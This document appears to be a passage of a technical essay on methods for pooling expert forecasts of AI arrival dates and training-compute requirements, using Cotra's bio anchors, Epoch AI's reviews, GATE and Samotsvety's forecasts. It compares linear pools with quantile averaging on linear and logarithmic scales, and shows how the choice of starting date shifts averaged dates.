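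TU Delft's course page *How to construct experts’ distributions* justifies the flat density with an expert whose answers are 10, 40 and 65. The expert has not said that some values between 10 and 40 are more likely than others, so the method treats them all as equally likely. The range from 10 to 20 then gets 15% of the probability and the range from 20 to 40 gets 30%. The same argument could be applied just as well on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling is equally likely and both ranges get 22.5%.

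For the tails, the method uses one range for the whole panel, so one expert's answers can change the tails of everyone else's curve. The range runs from the lowest of the experts' lower quantiles to the highest of their upper quantiles, and the analyst usually extends it at each end by 10% of its width. For Dana's and Eli's 10% and 90% quantiles in FLOP, this gives a lower limit of about −10³³. Hanea and Nane note that users of the method's software, Excalibur, have to cut off unrealistic ranges themselves. Cutting this one off at zero leaves a range from 0 to 1.1 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Applying the same formula to the exponents gives a range from about 10²⁴ to 8 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

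The background can also affect the experts' weights. The Classical Model bases these on a calibration score multiplied by an information score. The calibration score depends on how often the true values of test questions fall between an expert's quantiles, so it is the same on either scale. The information score is calculated relative to the background, so it changes with the scale. If Dana and Eli were equally well calibrated and the analyst set weights for this question alone, Eli would get about 67% of the weight with the uniform background and 89% with the log-uniform one.

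Hanea and Nane recommend the log-uniform background when the experts' answers span more than four orders of magnitude. They say the choice is based on experience, not theory, and that analysts can test it afterwards by trying the alternative.

The next table shows the equal-weight linear pool of Dana's and Eli's forecasts under each method. The straight lines use the ranges just described, and the gamma curves match each forecaster's 10% quantile and median.

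| Curve for each forecaster | Pooled probability below 10²⁸ FLOP | Pooled 10% point | Pooled median | Pooled 90% point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on a linear axis | 30% | 1 × 10²⁶ | 9 × 10²⁹ | 8 × 10³³ |
| Straight on a logarithmic axis | 40% | 2 × 10²⁵ | 7 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10³³ |
| Lognormal | 38% | 2 × 10²⁵ | 7 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10³² |
| Gamma | 36% | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10³¹ |

### How Epoch AI filled the gaps

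Epoch AI's 2023 review of forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive covered five forecasts from explicit models and five based on judgment. For each one, it tabulated the probability of arrival by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and the years in which the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Some forecasts didn't include all of these numbers, so Epoch AI fitted a gamma distribution to the known points, read the missing values off the curve, and used the fitted curves for pooling. It warned that the procedure had "an important subjective component" and would probably misrepresent the forecasters' beliefs in some important ways.

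Holden Karnofsky's forecast shows how much the choice of curve can matter. In a series of blog posts on AI timelines, he gave a probability of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Epoch AI fitted a curve to only the last two points, and it reaches 10% in 2024 and 24% in 2030. Two other curves are also compatible with what Karnofsky wrote. A lognormal through the same two points, counting from 2023, gives about 16% by 2030, and a straight line from 0% in 2023 to 50% in 2060 gives about 9%.

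Epoch AI combined the model-based forecasts with a weighted linear pool, treating each model's weight as the probability that its assumptions were right. This gave a median of 2089 and a 90% point of 3022. For the judgment-based forecasts it used the geometric mean of odds, which gave a median of 2045 and a 90% point of 2107. Epoch AI cautioned that the aggregates were sensitive to the weights and "even more so to choice of aggregation methodology", especially for the model-based forecasts, which differed more from one another and had heavier tails. Although that warning was about the pooling rule, the 90% point of 3022 must also depend heavily on the fitted tails, because it is more than nine centuries after the last date in the table of probabilities.

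### Three answers and a two-parameter curve

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined how fitting gamma curves affected the results of the survey by Grace and colleagues. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and the original analysis fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's three points before averaging the probabilities. Adamczewski argued that the fits distorted beliefs the respondents had stated outright, because a gamma distribution can generally match only two such points.

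The typical fit was acceptable, but some were very poor. The original method minimised squared errors in probability, so an error of 5 percentage points counted the same at 50% as at 99%. In the worst cases, the curve matched two answers closely but was far from the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% answer. One respondent gave a 90% probability of arrival within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, multiplying the odds by 777. A logarithmic measure of error, which penalises mistakes near 0% and 100% more heavily, avoided such extreme cases.

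He then replaced the gammas with flexible curves that pass through all three points, which hardly changed the pooled distribution. Using the logarithmic measure of error or other standard families, such as the Weibull, also made little difference. He suggested this might be because most of the original fits were acceptable, but said he did not fully understand why the effect was so small.

### Why compute is different

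This result is reassuring for surveys about years, but it does not carry over to compute, partly because of the ratio between a forecaster's answers. For the survey's question about machines that can do every task, Adamczewski reports median answers of 5, 20 and 50 years for probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. Suppose one respondent gave exactly these answers. The table compares the probabilities that different curves give to arrival within 10 years and to Dana's requirement being below 10²⁸ FLOP. Each of these thresholds is the geometric mean of the forecaster's 10% quantile and median.

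| Curve through the 10% quantile and median | Arrival within 10 years | Requirement below 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Straight on a linear axis | 23% | 10% |
| Gamma | 24% | 22% |
| Lognormal | 26% | 26% |
| Straight on a logarithmic axis | 30% | 30% |

The survey respondent's median is 4 times their 10% quantile, while Dana's is 10,000 times hers. The gamma distribution fitted to the respondent's 10% quantile and median, 5 and 20 years, has a 90% quantile of about 52 years, close to their answer of 50. The 90% quantile of Dana's gamma differs from her answer by a factor of more than 200.

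The number of forecasters probably matters too. In a large survey, a curve that is too high for one respondent can offset one that is too low for another, and a few bad fits have little effect. But a pool of compute estimates may have only a few members. The estimates can also be much further apart than most people's waiting times. According to Epoch AI, Cotra's comparisons with biology run from 10²⁴ to 10⁵² FLOP.

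Some forecasts of years also have a wide range. In the same survey, the mean answer for the 90% point was about 457,000 years and the median was 50, so at least one respondent must have given an enormous number. That answer would push the panel's range past Hanea and Nane's threshold of four orders of magnitude, even though most of the answers fit easily within two.

### Checks on the fitted curves

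The most direct check is to redraw every curve on the other axis and pool again. If the pooled result barely changes, the choice of axis doesn't matter for that panel. For Dana and Eli, the median moves by about one order of magnitude, and anyone who publishes a single figure should also report the range between the two medians.

The comparison should include the pooled 10% and 90% points, because distributions with the same median can differ in the tails. Replacing the straight lines on the logarithmic axis with lognormal curves leaves Dana and Eli's pooled median at 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP but lowers the 90% point by a factor of more than three. The gamma curves lower the 90% point by a factor of more than a hundred.

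Publishing the raw quantiles beside the fitted curves lets readers see what the forecasters said and try another method. The survey respondents typed numbers into text fields and never saw the curves that analysts later fitted to their answers. Adamczewski suggests that the raw answers may be the better guide to a single question asked in a single way. Complete curves are still needed to combine respondents who gave years with those who gave probabilities, or to compare surveys from different years.

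Asking for more quantiles also helps. At 10²⁹ FLOP, Dana's linear curve gives 14% and her logarithmic curve gives 40%. If she adds that her 25% quantile is 10²⁸ FLOP, the two curves agree there, and their values at 10²⁹ move closer, to 27% and 37.5%.

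## Pooling estimates of training compute

Forecasters usually multiply several rough factors together to estimate how much compute it would take to train a system that doesn't exist yet. In the best-known example, a 2020 report, Cotra arrived at six very different estimates and had to pool them.

### Cotra's six anchors

Cotra called her comparisons with biology "anchors". For the lifetime anchor, she multiplied the brain's speed, which she put at about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, by the roughly one billion seconds (32 years) a person takes to reach peak productivity, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP. She expected engineers to need about a thousand times more compute than nature does, so she set the median at 10²⁷ FLOP. For the evolution anchor, she multiplied the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons by 10²⁵ FLOP a second for all the animals alive at once, which gives 10⁴¹ FLOP.

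The other four anchors estimate the cost of training a neural network about as powerful as a brain:

training compute = F × H × K·P^α.

F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in a second. H is the horizon length, roughly the number of subjective seconds the model must run before anyone can tell whether a change to it has helped. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and K·P^α is the number of training examples a network of that size needs. Cotra centred F on 10¹⁶. Three of the anchors set P at around 3 × 10¹⁴ and differ only in horizon length, which has a median of about half a minute, nine hours or a year. The genome anchor also uses a long horizon but sets P at 7.5 × 10⁸, the number of bytes in the human genome.

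| Anchor | Median requirement, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ (after the adjustment below) | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | none given | 10% |

The six estimates share some of their inputs. Cotra noted that a tenfold increase in F raises the training compute of the neural network anchors about a hundredfold, because a model that does more computation also tends to have more parameters and so needs more data. If her estimate of the brain's speed is ten times too low, the neural network anchors, which have 65% of the weight, are all about a hundred times too low.

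She also adjusted the low end of each distribution. AlphaStar, an AI system that plays StarCraft, had taken about 10²³ FLOP to train. If that were enough for a transformative model, she reasoned, some company would probably have trained one already. She therefore ruled out values below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷, with smaller reductions for higher values. This removed about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's probability and about 30% of the lifetime anchor's, whose median rose to 10²⁸ FLOP.

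Evidence against part of an anchor's range is also evidence against the anchor. Under Bayes' rule, an anchor that loses 30% of its probability keeps 70% of its weight, before all the weights are rescaled to total 100%. Cotra made this adjustment by judgment, treating the evidence as cutting the lifetime anchor's credibility by almost half, and gave it a weight of 5%.

She chose the weights for the two highest anchors by thinking about cumulative probabilities. She gave about an 80% probability that the compute implied by the long-horizon anchor or a lower one would be enough, and about 90% for the evolution anchor or a lower one. The four lowest anchors already had 65%, which left 15% for the long-horizon anchor and 10% for the evolution anchor. She then added up the weighted densities, which is a linear pool.

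### What newer models use

Epoch AI's *GATE* model uses Cotra's range of 10³³ to 10⁴¹ FLOP and cites a median of 10³⁶ from Davidson (2023), who extended Cotra's model. The midpoint of the range is 10³⁷ on a logarithmic scale and 5 × 10⁴⁰ on a linear scale, so *GATE*'s central value of 10³⁶·⁵ is close to the midpoint only on a logarithmic scale.

*GATE* mostly leaves disagreement about the requirement to its users, who can change the number within the range and compare the results. The model includes a planner who decides how much to invest in AI. An optional add-on makes this planner unsure which of several curves (five by default) correctly links compute to automation. The user gives each curve a probability, and the planner revises these probabilities as automation proceeds. Like Cotra's anchors, the curves are weighted rival hypotheses.

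Other work has taken Cotra's distribution of compute requirements as given. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) collected forecasts from 169 people, including 80 "superforecasters" with strong records on shorter-term questions. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar replaced some of Cotra's other inputs with the superforecasters' medians. The chance that enough compute would be attainable by 2050 fell from about 46% to 20%. None of that drop reflects disagreement about the requirement, because Hadshar did not use the tournament's forecasts in that part of the model.

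The 2026 essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes the errors in Cotra's forecast mainly to her assumption that algorithmic efficiency would grow more slowly than it did. It argues that her anchors fit both the progress since 2020 and the distance AI still seems to have to go. This is weak support for the anchors, because nobody can yet measure that distance.

A panel of Cotra, Davidson and *GATE* would therefore contain far fewer than three independent opinions. Pooling them with equal weights would count Cotra's reasoning several times.

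The numbers may also assume algorithms from different years. Cotra's requirement assumes the algorithms of 2020. *GATE* counts "effective FLOP", which measures algorithmic efficiency relative to the start of 2025, and doesn't mention converting from Cotra's baseline when it explains the 10³⁶·⁵. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports an estimate that algorithms have been getting about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, the five years between the two baselines would change the compute requirement by a factor of 3⁵, or about 240.

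The choice of capability matters even more. *GATE*'s requirement is for automating every task in the economy. Under its default settings, the easiest tasks that AI cannot yet do need only about 10³⁰·⁵ FLOP, six orders of magnitude less. Two forecasters who agreed completely about the technology could therefore differ by six orders of magnitude because one was estimating the compute for the first new tasks and the other for the last. Pooling can't fix that, so they would first have to agree on a definition of the capability.

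### Two forecasters six orders apart

Suppose forecasters A and B estimate the training compute needed for the same capability, assuming the same algorithms. A's median is 10²⁸ FLOP, with a standard deviation of 2 orders of magnitude. B's median is 10³⁴, with a standard deviation of 3. Both distributions are lognormal, so the exponents follow bell curves. At z standard deviations from the median, A's quantile is 10^(28 + 2z) and B's is 10^(34 + 3z).

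Log-scale quantile averaging takes the average of the two exponents:

½(28 + 2z) + ½(34 + 3z) = 31 + 2.5z.

The result is another lognormal distribution, with a median of 10³¹ and a standard deviation of 2.5 orders. Quantile averaging on the linear scale takes the average of the FLOP:

Q = ½ · 10^(28 + 2z) + ½ · 10^(34 + 3z).

At the median, z is 0 and this comes to 5 × 10³³.

The pooling methods also give different probabilities that 10²⁷ FLOP would be enough. That amount is half a standard deviation below A's median and 2.33 standard deviations below B's, so the probability is 30.9% under A and 1.0% under B. The linear pool averages these probabilities, which gives 15.9%. On the log-scale average, 10²⁷ is 4 orders of magnitude, or 1.6 standard deviations, below the median, so the probability is 5.5%. For the linear-scale average, Q equals 10²⁷ at z = −2.23, so the probability is 1.3%.

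| | 10% point | Median | 90% point | Chance that 10²⁷ is enough | Chance that more than 10³⁶ is needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁸ | 3.7 × 10³⁰ | 31% | 0.003% |
| B | 1.4 × 10³⁰ | 10³⁴ | 7.0 × 10³⁷ | 1.0% | 25% |
| Linear pool | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10³⁰ | 3.3 × 10³⁶ | 16% | 13% |
| Quantiles, logarithmic scale | 6.3 × 10²⁷ | 10³¹ | 1.6 × 10³⁴ | 5.5% | 2.3% |
| Quantiles, linear scale | 7.2 × 10²⁹ | 5 × 10³³ | 3.5 × 10³⁷ | 1.3% | 22% |

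As with Ana and Ben, the linear pool and the log-scale average have similar medians but very different tails. Here the medians are within a factor of four of each other, while the standard deviation is 2.5 orders of magnitude for the log-scale average and 3.9 for the linear pool.

The linear pool's median is closer to A's because A is more confident. The pooled cumulative probability reaches 50% where A's is as far above 50% as B's is below it. For two bell curves, that point is the same number of standard deviations from each median, so the pooled median's exponent is (3 × 28 + 2 × 34)/5 = 30.4. The median from log-scale quantile averaging doesn't depend on the forecasters' confidence, so it would still be 10³¹ if A's standard deviation were half an order of magnitude.

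### Why the highest forecaster dominates

At the median, B's figure is a million times A's, so A contributes about one part in a million to the average in FLOP. A's quantile is larger than B's only when z is below −6, which has a probability of about one in a billion. The linear-scale average is therefore, for practical purposes, B's forecast with every number halved.

On the linear scale, A's estimate has almost no effect on the pooled median. If she lowered her median to 10²⁰, the pooled median would still be 5 × 10³³, and she would have to multiply her estimate by 10,000 to raise the pooled median by 1%. If B multiplies his estimate by ten, the pooled median rises tenfold. On the logarithmic scale, a tenfold change by either forecaster changes the pooled median by a factor of 3.2. In the linear pool, a tenfold increase by A raises the median by a factor of four, and one by B raises it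 by a factor of 2.5.

The same thing happens in larger panels. Let M be the highest of n estimates, and suppose that each of the others is at least ten times smaller than the next one up. Their total is then at most

M × (1 + 1/10 + 1/100 + …) = 1.11M,

so the average lies between M/n and 1.11M/n. In orders of magnitude, that is log₁₀(n) below the highest estimate, give or take 0.05. Ten widely spread forecasters get a pooled value one order below the highest of them, and a hundred get one two orders below. With unequal weights, the pooled value is about M times the highest forecaster's weight.

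A majority makes little difference when quantiles are averaged on the linear scale. If ten forecasters share A's view and one holds B's, the pooled median is 9 × 10³², compared with 3.5 × 10²⁸ on the logarithmic scale and about 1.7 × 10²⁸ from the linear pool. Down-weighting B doesn't help much either. With only A and B on the panel, B's weight would have to fall to 0.1% to bring the linear-scale median down to 10³¹.

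Different forecasters can have the highest quantile at different probability levels. Suppose a third forecaster, C, has a median of 10³⁰ FLOP and a standard deviation of 6 orders of magnitude. C's quantiles pass B's at about the 91% level. Below that level, the average of the three forecasters' quantiles in FLOP is close to a third of B's. Above it, the average soon becomes a third of C's, so the least certain forecaster determines the pool's upper tail.

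Averaging on the linear scale preserves the mean of the linear pool, but for A and B that mean is about 10⁴⁴ FLOP, ten orders of magnitude above B's median and three above the evolution anchor. Under the linear-scale average, the probability that the requirement is that high is only about 0.03%. The mean depends almost entirely on the far end of B's upper tail, which a forecaster who stated a median and a standard deviation has probably not considered.

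### Rival hypotheses are different

A and B each gave an overall opinion. Either of them could be somewhat wrong, and the truth could well lie between their medians. Cotra's anchors are alternative assumptions, and she was asking which one was roughly right. In that case, probability theory says how to combine them:

P(T ≤ x) = P(H₁) · P(T ≤ x | H₁) + … + P(Hₙ) · P(T ≤ x | Hₙ),

where T is the requirement and H₁ to Hₙ are hypotheses of which exactly one is true. This is the linear pool, with the probability of each hypothesis as its weight, as in Epoch AI's pool of model-based forecasts.

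The anchors don't meet the condition perfectly. Cotra counted a hypothesis as right if the compute actually needed fell squarely within its range, regardless of how researchers trained the model, and the ranges overlap. A requirement of 10³⁴ FLOP would fit both the genome anchor and the medium-horizon anchor. The overlap makes the individual weights harder to interpret but has little effect on the pooled distribution, because moving weight between two similar components hardly changes their sum.

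For a rough comparison of the rules, give each of the six anchors a lognormal distribution with Cotra's median and a standard deviation of 3 orders. Her own distributions were more irregular. If we leave out the 10% for requirements beyond any anchor and scale up the other weights, the results are:

| Rule | Pooled median, FLOP | Chance that 10³⁰ is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 2 × 10³⁴ | 16% |
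| Quantiles, logarithmic scale | 4 × 10³⁴ | 6.5% |
| Quantiles, linear scale | 1 × 10⁴⁰ | 0.04% |

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says that the choice of anchors turned out not to matter much. It argues that the highest and lowest cancel out, and that the forecast barely changes if one keeps only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. The table supports this for the first two rules, since this medium-horizon anchor alone has a median of 3 × 10³⁴. But the anchors cancel out only on the logarithmic scale, where dropping the evolution anchor lowers the pooled median by a factor of about six. On the linear scale, the evolution anchor supplies nearly the whole average with only a ninth of the weight, and dropping it would lower the median by a factor of about 600.

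The remaining 10% causes even more trouble for quantile averaging. Cotra had no estimate of how much compute would be needed if every anchor was too low, so she drew an arbitrary distribution far to the right of her chart and called its location "completely irrelevant". That is true for the linear pool's median, which is about 10³⁵ whether the extra distribution is centred on 10⁴⁵ or 10⁶⁰. Log-scale quantile averaging gives a median of 4 × 10³⁵ in the first case and 10³⁷ in the second. Linear-scale quantile averaging gives a tenth of the chosen centre, 10⁴⁴ or 10⁵⁹. If the 10% represented the possibility that no amount of compute would be enough, quantile averaging would give an infinite median on both scales.

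Averaging quantiles can also centre the pool on values that are improbable under every hypothesis. For example, two equally weighted hypotheses might have medians of 10²⁸ and 10⁴¹, each with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. Averaging their quantiles on a log scale puts the median at 10³⁴·⁵ and gives a 68% chance that the requirement is within a factor of ten of it. Under either hypothesis alone, the chance of that range is about one in 50 million. Averaging on a linear scale puts the median at 5 × 10⁴⁰, which is quite likely under the higher hypothesis, but leaves practically no chance of a requirement near 10²⁸, where half the probability should be.

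When hypotheses give precise estimates, the average of their medians can fall outside all of their ranges on the linear scale as well as the logarithmic one. If one estimate is 10³⁰ FLOP and another is 10³¹, each accurate to within 20%, the average is 5.5 × 10³⁰ on the linear scale and 3.2 × 10³⁰ on the logarithmic scale, and both values are outside both ranges.

The linear pool has a weakness too, because its median can jump when the weights change. Cotra put an 80% chance on the long-horizon anchor or something requiring less compute being enough, but she could see how someone might put it at about a third. The pooled median would then move from around 10³⁵, with the last 10% included, to the evolution anchor's range or beyond. A pool with several humps is hard to sum up in one number, and its 10% and 90% points describe it better than the median does.

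People can also disagree about which hypothesis is right. Suppose two forecasters both accept the hypotheses centred on 10²⁸ and 10⁴¹, but one gives 80% to the lower and the other gives 80% to the higher. Their medians are about 10²⁸·³ and 10⁴⁰·⁷, and averaging these on a log scale again gives 10³⁴·⁵, which both consider almost impossible. The linear pool of their forecasts gives each hypothesis 50%, the average of their weights.

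If the forecasters had agreed on the hypothesis and differed about one of its factors, such as the brain's speed, an estimate between theirs would be plausible, and averaging quantiles would be a reasonable way to find one. Because we can't tell from a median and a standard deviation whether forecasters disagree about the hypothesis or about a factor within it, whoever pools compute estimates needs to ask them for their hypotheses and weights as well as their quantiles.

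## Pooling arrival dates: calendar years, years remaining and the starting date

Averaging arrival dates on a logarithmic scale requires choosing a starting date, because dates have no natural zero. The year 2040 is 14 years after 2026, 84 years after the 1956 workshop that launched AI research, and about 2,040 years after the start of the calendar. These intervals have different logarithms, so the average of several forecasts depends on the starting date. Compute requirements don't have this problem because zero FLOP means no computation, so "ten times as much" means the same thing to every forecaster.

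### Where the starting date cancels

Take the forecasters' dates at one probability level, such as their medians, and call them T₁ to Tₙ. If s is the starting date, the waiting times are T₁ − s to Tₙ − s. Averaging the waits and adding s back gives

s + w₁(T₁ − s) + … + wₙ(Tₙ − s) = w₁T₁ + … + wₙTₙ.

Because the weights sum to one, the average waiting time equals the average calendar year minus the starting date s, and converting back to a calendar year adds s again. This holds at every probability level, so linear quantile averaging produces the same distribution from calendar years as from waiting times, whatever the starting date.

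The geometric mean of the waits leads to the date

s + (T₁ − s)^w₁ · … · (Tₙ − s)^wₙ,

and here s does not cancel. Suppose two equally weighted dates lie D years apart, with their midpoint A years after the starting date. The waits are A − D/2 and A + D/2, and their geometric mean is

√(A² − D²/4).

An earlier starting date makes A larger and leaves D alone, so the result moves closer to A, which is the arithmetic mean.

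At the start of 2027, medians of 2032 and 2072 are 5 and 45 years away, like Ana's and Ben's. The geometric mean of these waits is √(625 − 400) = 15 years, which gives 2042. If we take logarithms of the calendar years instead, the gap is still 40 years but A is 2,052 rather than 25. The geometric mean is then 2051.9, only about five weeks before the arithmetic mean of 2052.

Taking logarithms of calendar years has so little effect because the logarithm is almost a straight line between 2023 and 2250, with its slope falling by a tenth. The logarithm of the number of years after 2023 is much more curved, with a slope more than four times as steep at 50 years as at 225.

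### Eight forecasts from January 2023

A published set of forecasts shows how this can mislead. Samotsvety (2023), a forecasting group, met on 21 January 2023 to update its forecasts for Epoch AI's review. Eight members gave the years by which they thought it 10%, 50% and 90% likely that a system would be able to pass an adversarial Turing test against a well-informed human with access to experts. In an adversarial test, the judges try hard to unmask the machine. The first two averages below are the group's own, and the third uses waits measured from the start of 2023.

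| Forecaster | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2028 | 2034 | none |
| F3 | 2027 | 2039 | 2120 |
| F4 | 2025 | 2039 | 2088 |
| F5 | 2025 | 2037 | 2075 |
| F6 | 2025 | 2035 | none |
| F7 | 2026 | 2037 | 2250 |
| F8 | 2026 | 2050 | 2200 |
| F9 | 2026 | 2060 | 2250 |
| Arithmetic mean | 2026 | 2041 | 2164 |
| Geometric mean of calendar years | 2026 | 2041 | 2163 |
| Geometric mean of waits from 2023 | 2026 | 2040 | 2143 |

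For the 90% year, the arithmetic and geometric means differ by about 21 years when they are taken over waits, whereas the two published averages, taken over calendar years, differ by at most a year. The gap is larger for waits because the six forecasters' 90% years have a standard deviation of 80 years, which is less than 4% of the average year, 2164, but 57% of the average wait of 141 years.

At the median, the scale hardly matters on either reading, because half of the forecasters chose years from 2037 to 2039 and the longest wait is little more than three times the shortest. The linear pool gives a similar date. If we join each forecaster's published points with straight lines, the average probability of all eight reaches 50% around the end of 2040.

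F1 and F6 gave no 90% year because each put the chance of such a system ever arriving between 80% and 90%. Both cited catastrophes that might prevent it. Samotsvety averaged the other six, so its 90% year comes from a smaller panel than its median year and leaves out the two forecasters with the earliest medians, 2034 and 2035.

F1 and F6 gave no 90% date, so their waits are infinite, and a single infinite wait makes both the arithmetic and the geometric mean infinite. The harmonic mean stays finite because an infinite wait counts as a rate of zero. It gives about 2158 for all eight forecasters and 2124 for the six who gave dates. The median also stays finite, because F1 and F6 simply rank last. The two middle 90% years are then 2200 and 2250, which puts the median at 2225. Without F1 and F6, it is 2160. Leaving them out thus moves the median 65 years earlier, three times the difference between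 the two scales.

Samotsvety also published ranges around its averages. The 95% range for the 90% year ran from 2008 to 2320, starting 15 years before the group met. The group calculated it as the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, so it is symmetric in calendar years. Doing the same with logarithms of calendar years would only move the start to 2012. With logarithms of waits from 2023, the range runs from about 2057 to 2450. That range can't start before 2023, but it ends two centuries after the latest date anyone gave. Six answers are too few to show whether such a long tail is realistic.

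### The starting date as a parameter

Log-scale averaging of dates is therefore a family of rules, one for each starting date. These are the group's pooled years under several members of the family:

| Starting date | Pooled 50% year | Pooled 90% year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2039.9 | 2143.0 |
| 2000 | 2040.6 | 2146.5 |
| 1900 | 2041.1 | 2153.6 |
| 1000 | 2041.3 | 2161.6 |
| 0 | 2041.4 | 2162.6 |
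| Arithmetic mean | 2041.4 | 2163.8 |

An earlier starting date moves the result closer to the arithmetic mean, and a later one moves it further away. A starting date just before 2075, the earliest of the 90% years, would shrink F5's wait to almost nothing and bring the pooled 90% year down to just after 2075. An analyst can therefore get any answer between the earliest forecast and the arithmetic mean by choosing the starting date.

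The choice of the Western calendar is arbitrary. Official documents in Japan number years from the emperor's accession, which makes 2023 the fifth year of the Reiwa era. Averaging logarithms of Reiwa years puts the pooled 90% year at about 2144, almost 19 years earlier than averaging logarithms of Western years, even though the underlying forecasts are the same.

The date of the forecast is a more natural starting date. The usual case for logarithms is that errors may grow in proportion to how far ahead a forecaster is looking, and forecasters look ahead from the day they answer. For this group, moving the starting date one year later would lower the pooled 90% year by only about two months and the pooled median by less than one month. But the starting date can matter far more when a panel is more divided, and the date of the forecast changes every time someone repeats the exercise.

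### Pooling the same dates again

Return to the medians of 2032 and 2072, and suppose that neither forecaster changes them as the years go by. Someone pools them afresh each January, counting waits from that day:

| Start of | Waits | Linear result | Logarithmic result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5 and 45 | 2052 | 2042.0 |
| 2028 | 4 and 44 | 2052 | 2041.3 |
| 2029 | 3 and 43 | 2052 | 2040.4 |
| 2030 | 2 and 42 | 2052 | 2039.2 |
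| 2031 | 1 and 41 | 2052 | 2037.4 |

Over four years, the logarithmic result moves almost five years earlier, although neither forecast has changed. Pooling on a logarithmic scale depends on the proportion by which each wait shrinks, and four years cut the shorter wait to a fifth of its length but take less than a tenth off the longer one. The pooled wait therefore falls by 8.6 years, from 15 to 6.4, which is more than twice the time that has passed.

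For any panel, the speed of this drift at a given moment is

G/H − 1 years per year,

where G and H are the geometric and harmonic means of the waits. With waits of 5 and 45 years, that is 15/9 − 1, or about eight months a year. By the start of 2031 it is 2.3 years a year. The harmonic mean depends heavily on the shortest wait, so the drift speeds up as the earliest forecast approaches.

Publishing a pooled date every year this way may give the impression that forecasters have become more confident of an early arrival. One remedy is to keep the starting date at 2027 for the whole series, which holds the result at 2042 until a forecaster revises their forecast, but 2027 gradually becomes less accurate as the date of the forecasts. Another is to publish two figures each year, one from the old starting date and one from the new, so that readers can separate the effect of moving the starting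 date from changes of opinion.

### Forecasters who revise

Keeping the same median after years without arrival implies a shift toward earlier arrival. Ana put 40% of her probability on the first four years. If they pass without arrival, she should remove that 40% and scale up the rest, which moves her median from 2032 to 2037. If she still gives 2032 at the start of 2031, she must have seen evidence that moved her median five years earlier. The earlier pooled date then partly reflects that evidence, though the arithmetic would have produced the same date whatever her reasons for keeping 2032.

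The next table compares three ways in which the forecasters might behave, again pooled at the start of 2031.

| Behaviour since 2027 | Ana's median | Ben's median | Linear result | Logarithmic result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep their dates | 2032 | 2072 | 2052 | 2037 |
| Keep their waits | 2036 | 2076 | 2056 | 2046 |
| Remove the four years that have passed | 2037 | 2077 | 2057 | 2048 |

Forecasters' waits stay the same if they think the chance of arrival, given that it hasn't happened yet, is the same every year. Every pooled date then moves one year later each year. When Ana and Ben remove the years that have passed, both medians move five years later, and so does the linear result. The logarithmic result moves slightly more, from 2042 to 2047.6, because Ana's wait has grown by a fifth.

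Some forecasters revise even faster. Several members of Samotsvety still gave substantial weight to sceptical estimates from sources such as Laplace's law, a rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. After n years without arrival, the rule gives a median wait of n + 1 years, so each further year without arrival adds one year to the wait and two to the date. If the rule gave a median date of 2072 at the start of 2027, it would give 2080 four years later.

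The linear pool doesn't depend on the scale's starting date, but it does depend on how the pooler treats the years that pass. At the start of 2027, Ana's and Ben's linear pool had a median of 13.7 years, or late 2040. If four years pass without an arrival and the pooler removes them from the pooled curve, the median becomes 2049. If Ana and Ben instead each remove those years from their own forecasts and the pooler combines the results with equal weights, the median becomes 2043. The medians differ because Ben had given a 96% chance of no arrival in those four years and Ana only 60%, so removing the years from the pooled curve raises Ben's weight to 61%. Returning to equal weights ignores that his forecast has done better so far.

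Forecasters have revised their dates in both directions. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a research group known for a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development in 2027. Early in 2026, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that his forecast had moved later, to "around 2030", because progress had been slower than in the scenario. By April he was moving his dates earlier again. Revisions may also change a forecast's spread. The AI Futures Project expected to become slightly more confident if another year of data pointed to the same dates or earlier ones, but perhaps less confident if it pointed to later ones, because the right tail would then cover more years. A delay could therefore move the 90% year much further than the median, and the choice of scale usually matters most in the late quantiles.

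### Forecasts made on different dates

The choice of starting date doesn't affect a linear average of waiting times, as long as every wait is counted from the same date. Suppose one forecaster said "30 years" at the start of 2020 and another said "10 years" at the start of 2026. Their forecasts are for 2050 and 2036, so the linear average should be 2043. Averaging the two waits gives 20 years, which leads to 2046 if counted from 2026 and 2040 if counted from 2020.

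The safe order is to convert all forecasts to calendar years first and then, for a logarithmic average, subtract a common starting date. Starting from 2026, the waits are 24 and 10 years, and their logarithmic average gives 2041.5. Starting from 2020, they are 30 and 16 years, and the result is 2041.9, so the choice of common date makes little difference here. Averaging the original figures of 30 and 10 years logarithmically gives 17.3 years, which means 2037 if counted from 2020 and 2043 if counted from 2026.

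Repeated surveys raise the same issue. The AI Impacts survey, whose 2023 round Grace and colleagues reported, has asked about fixed numbers of years from the date of each round, so, as Adamczewski points out, the same question refers to a different calendar year each time.

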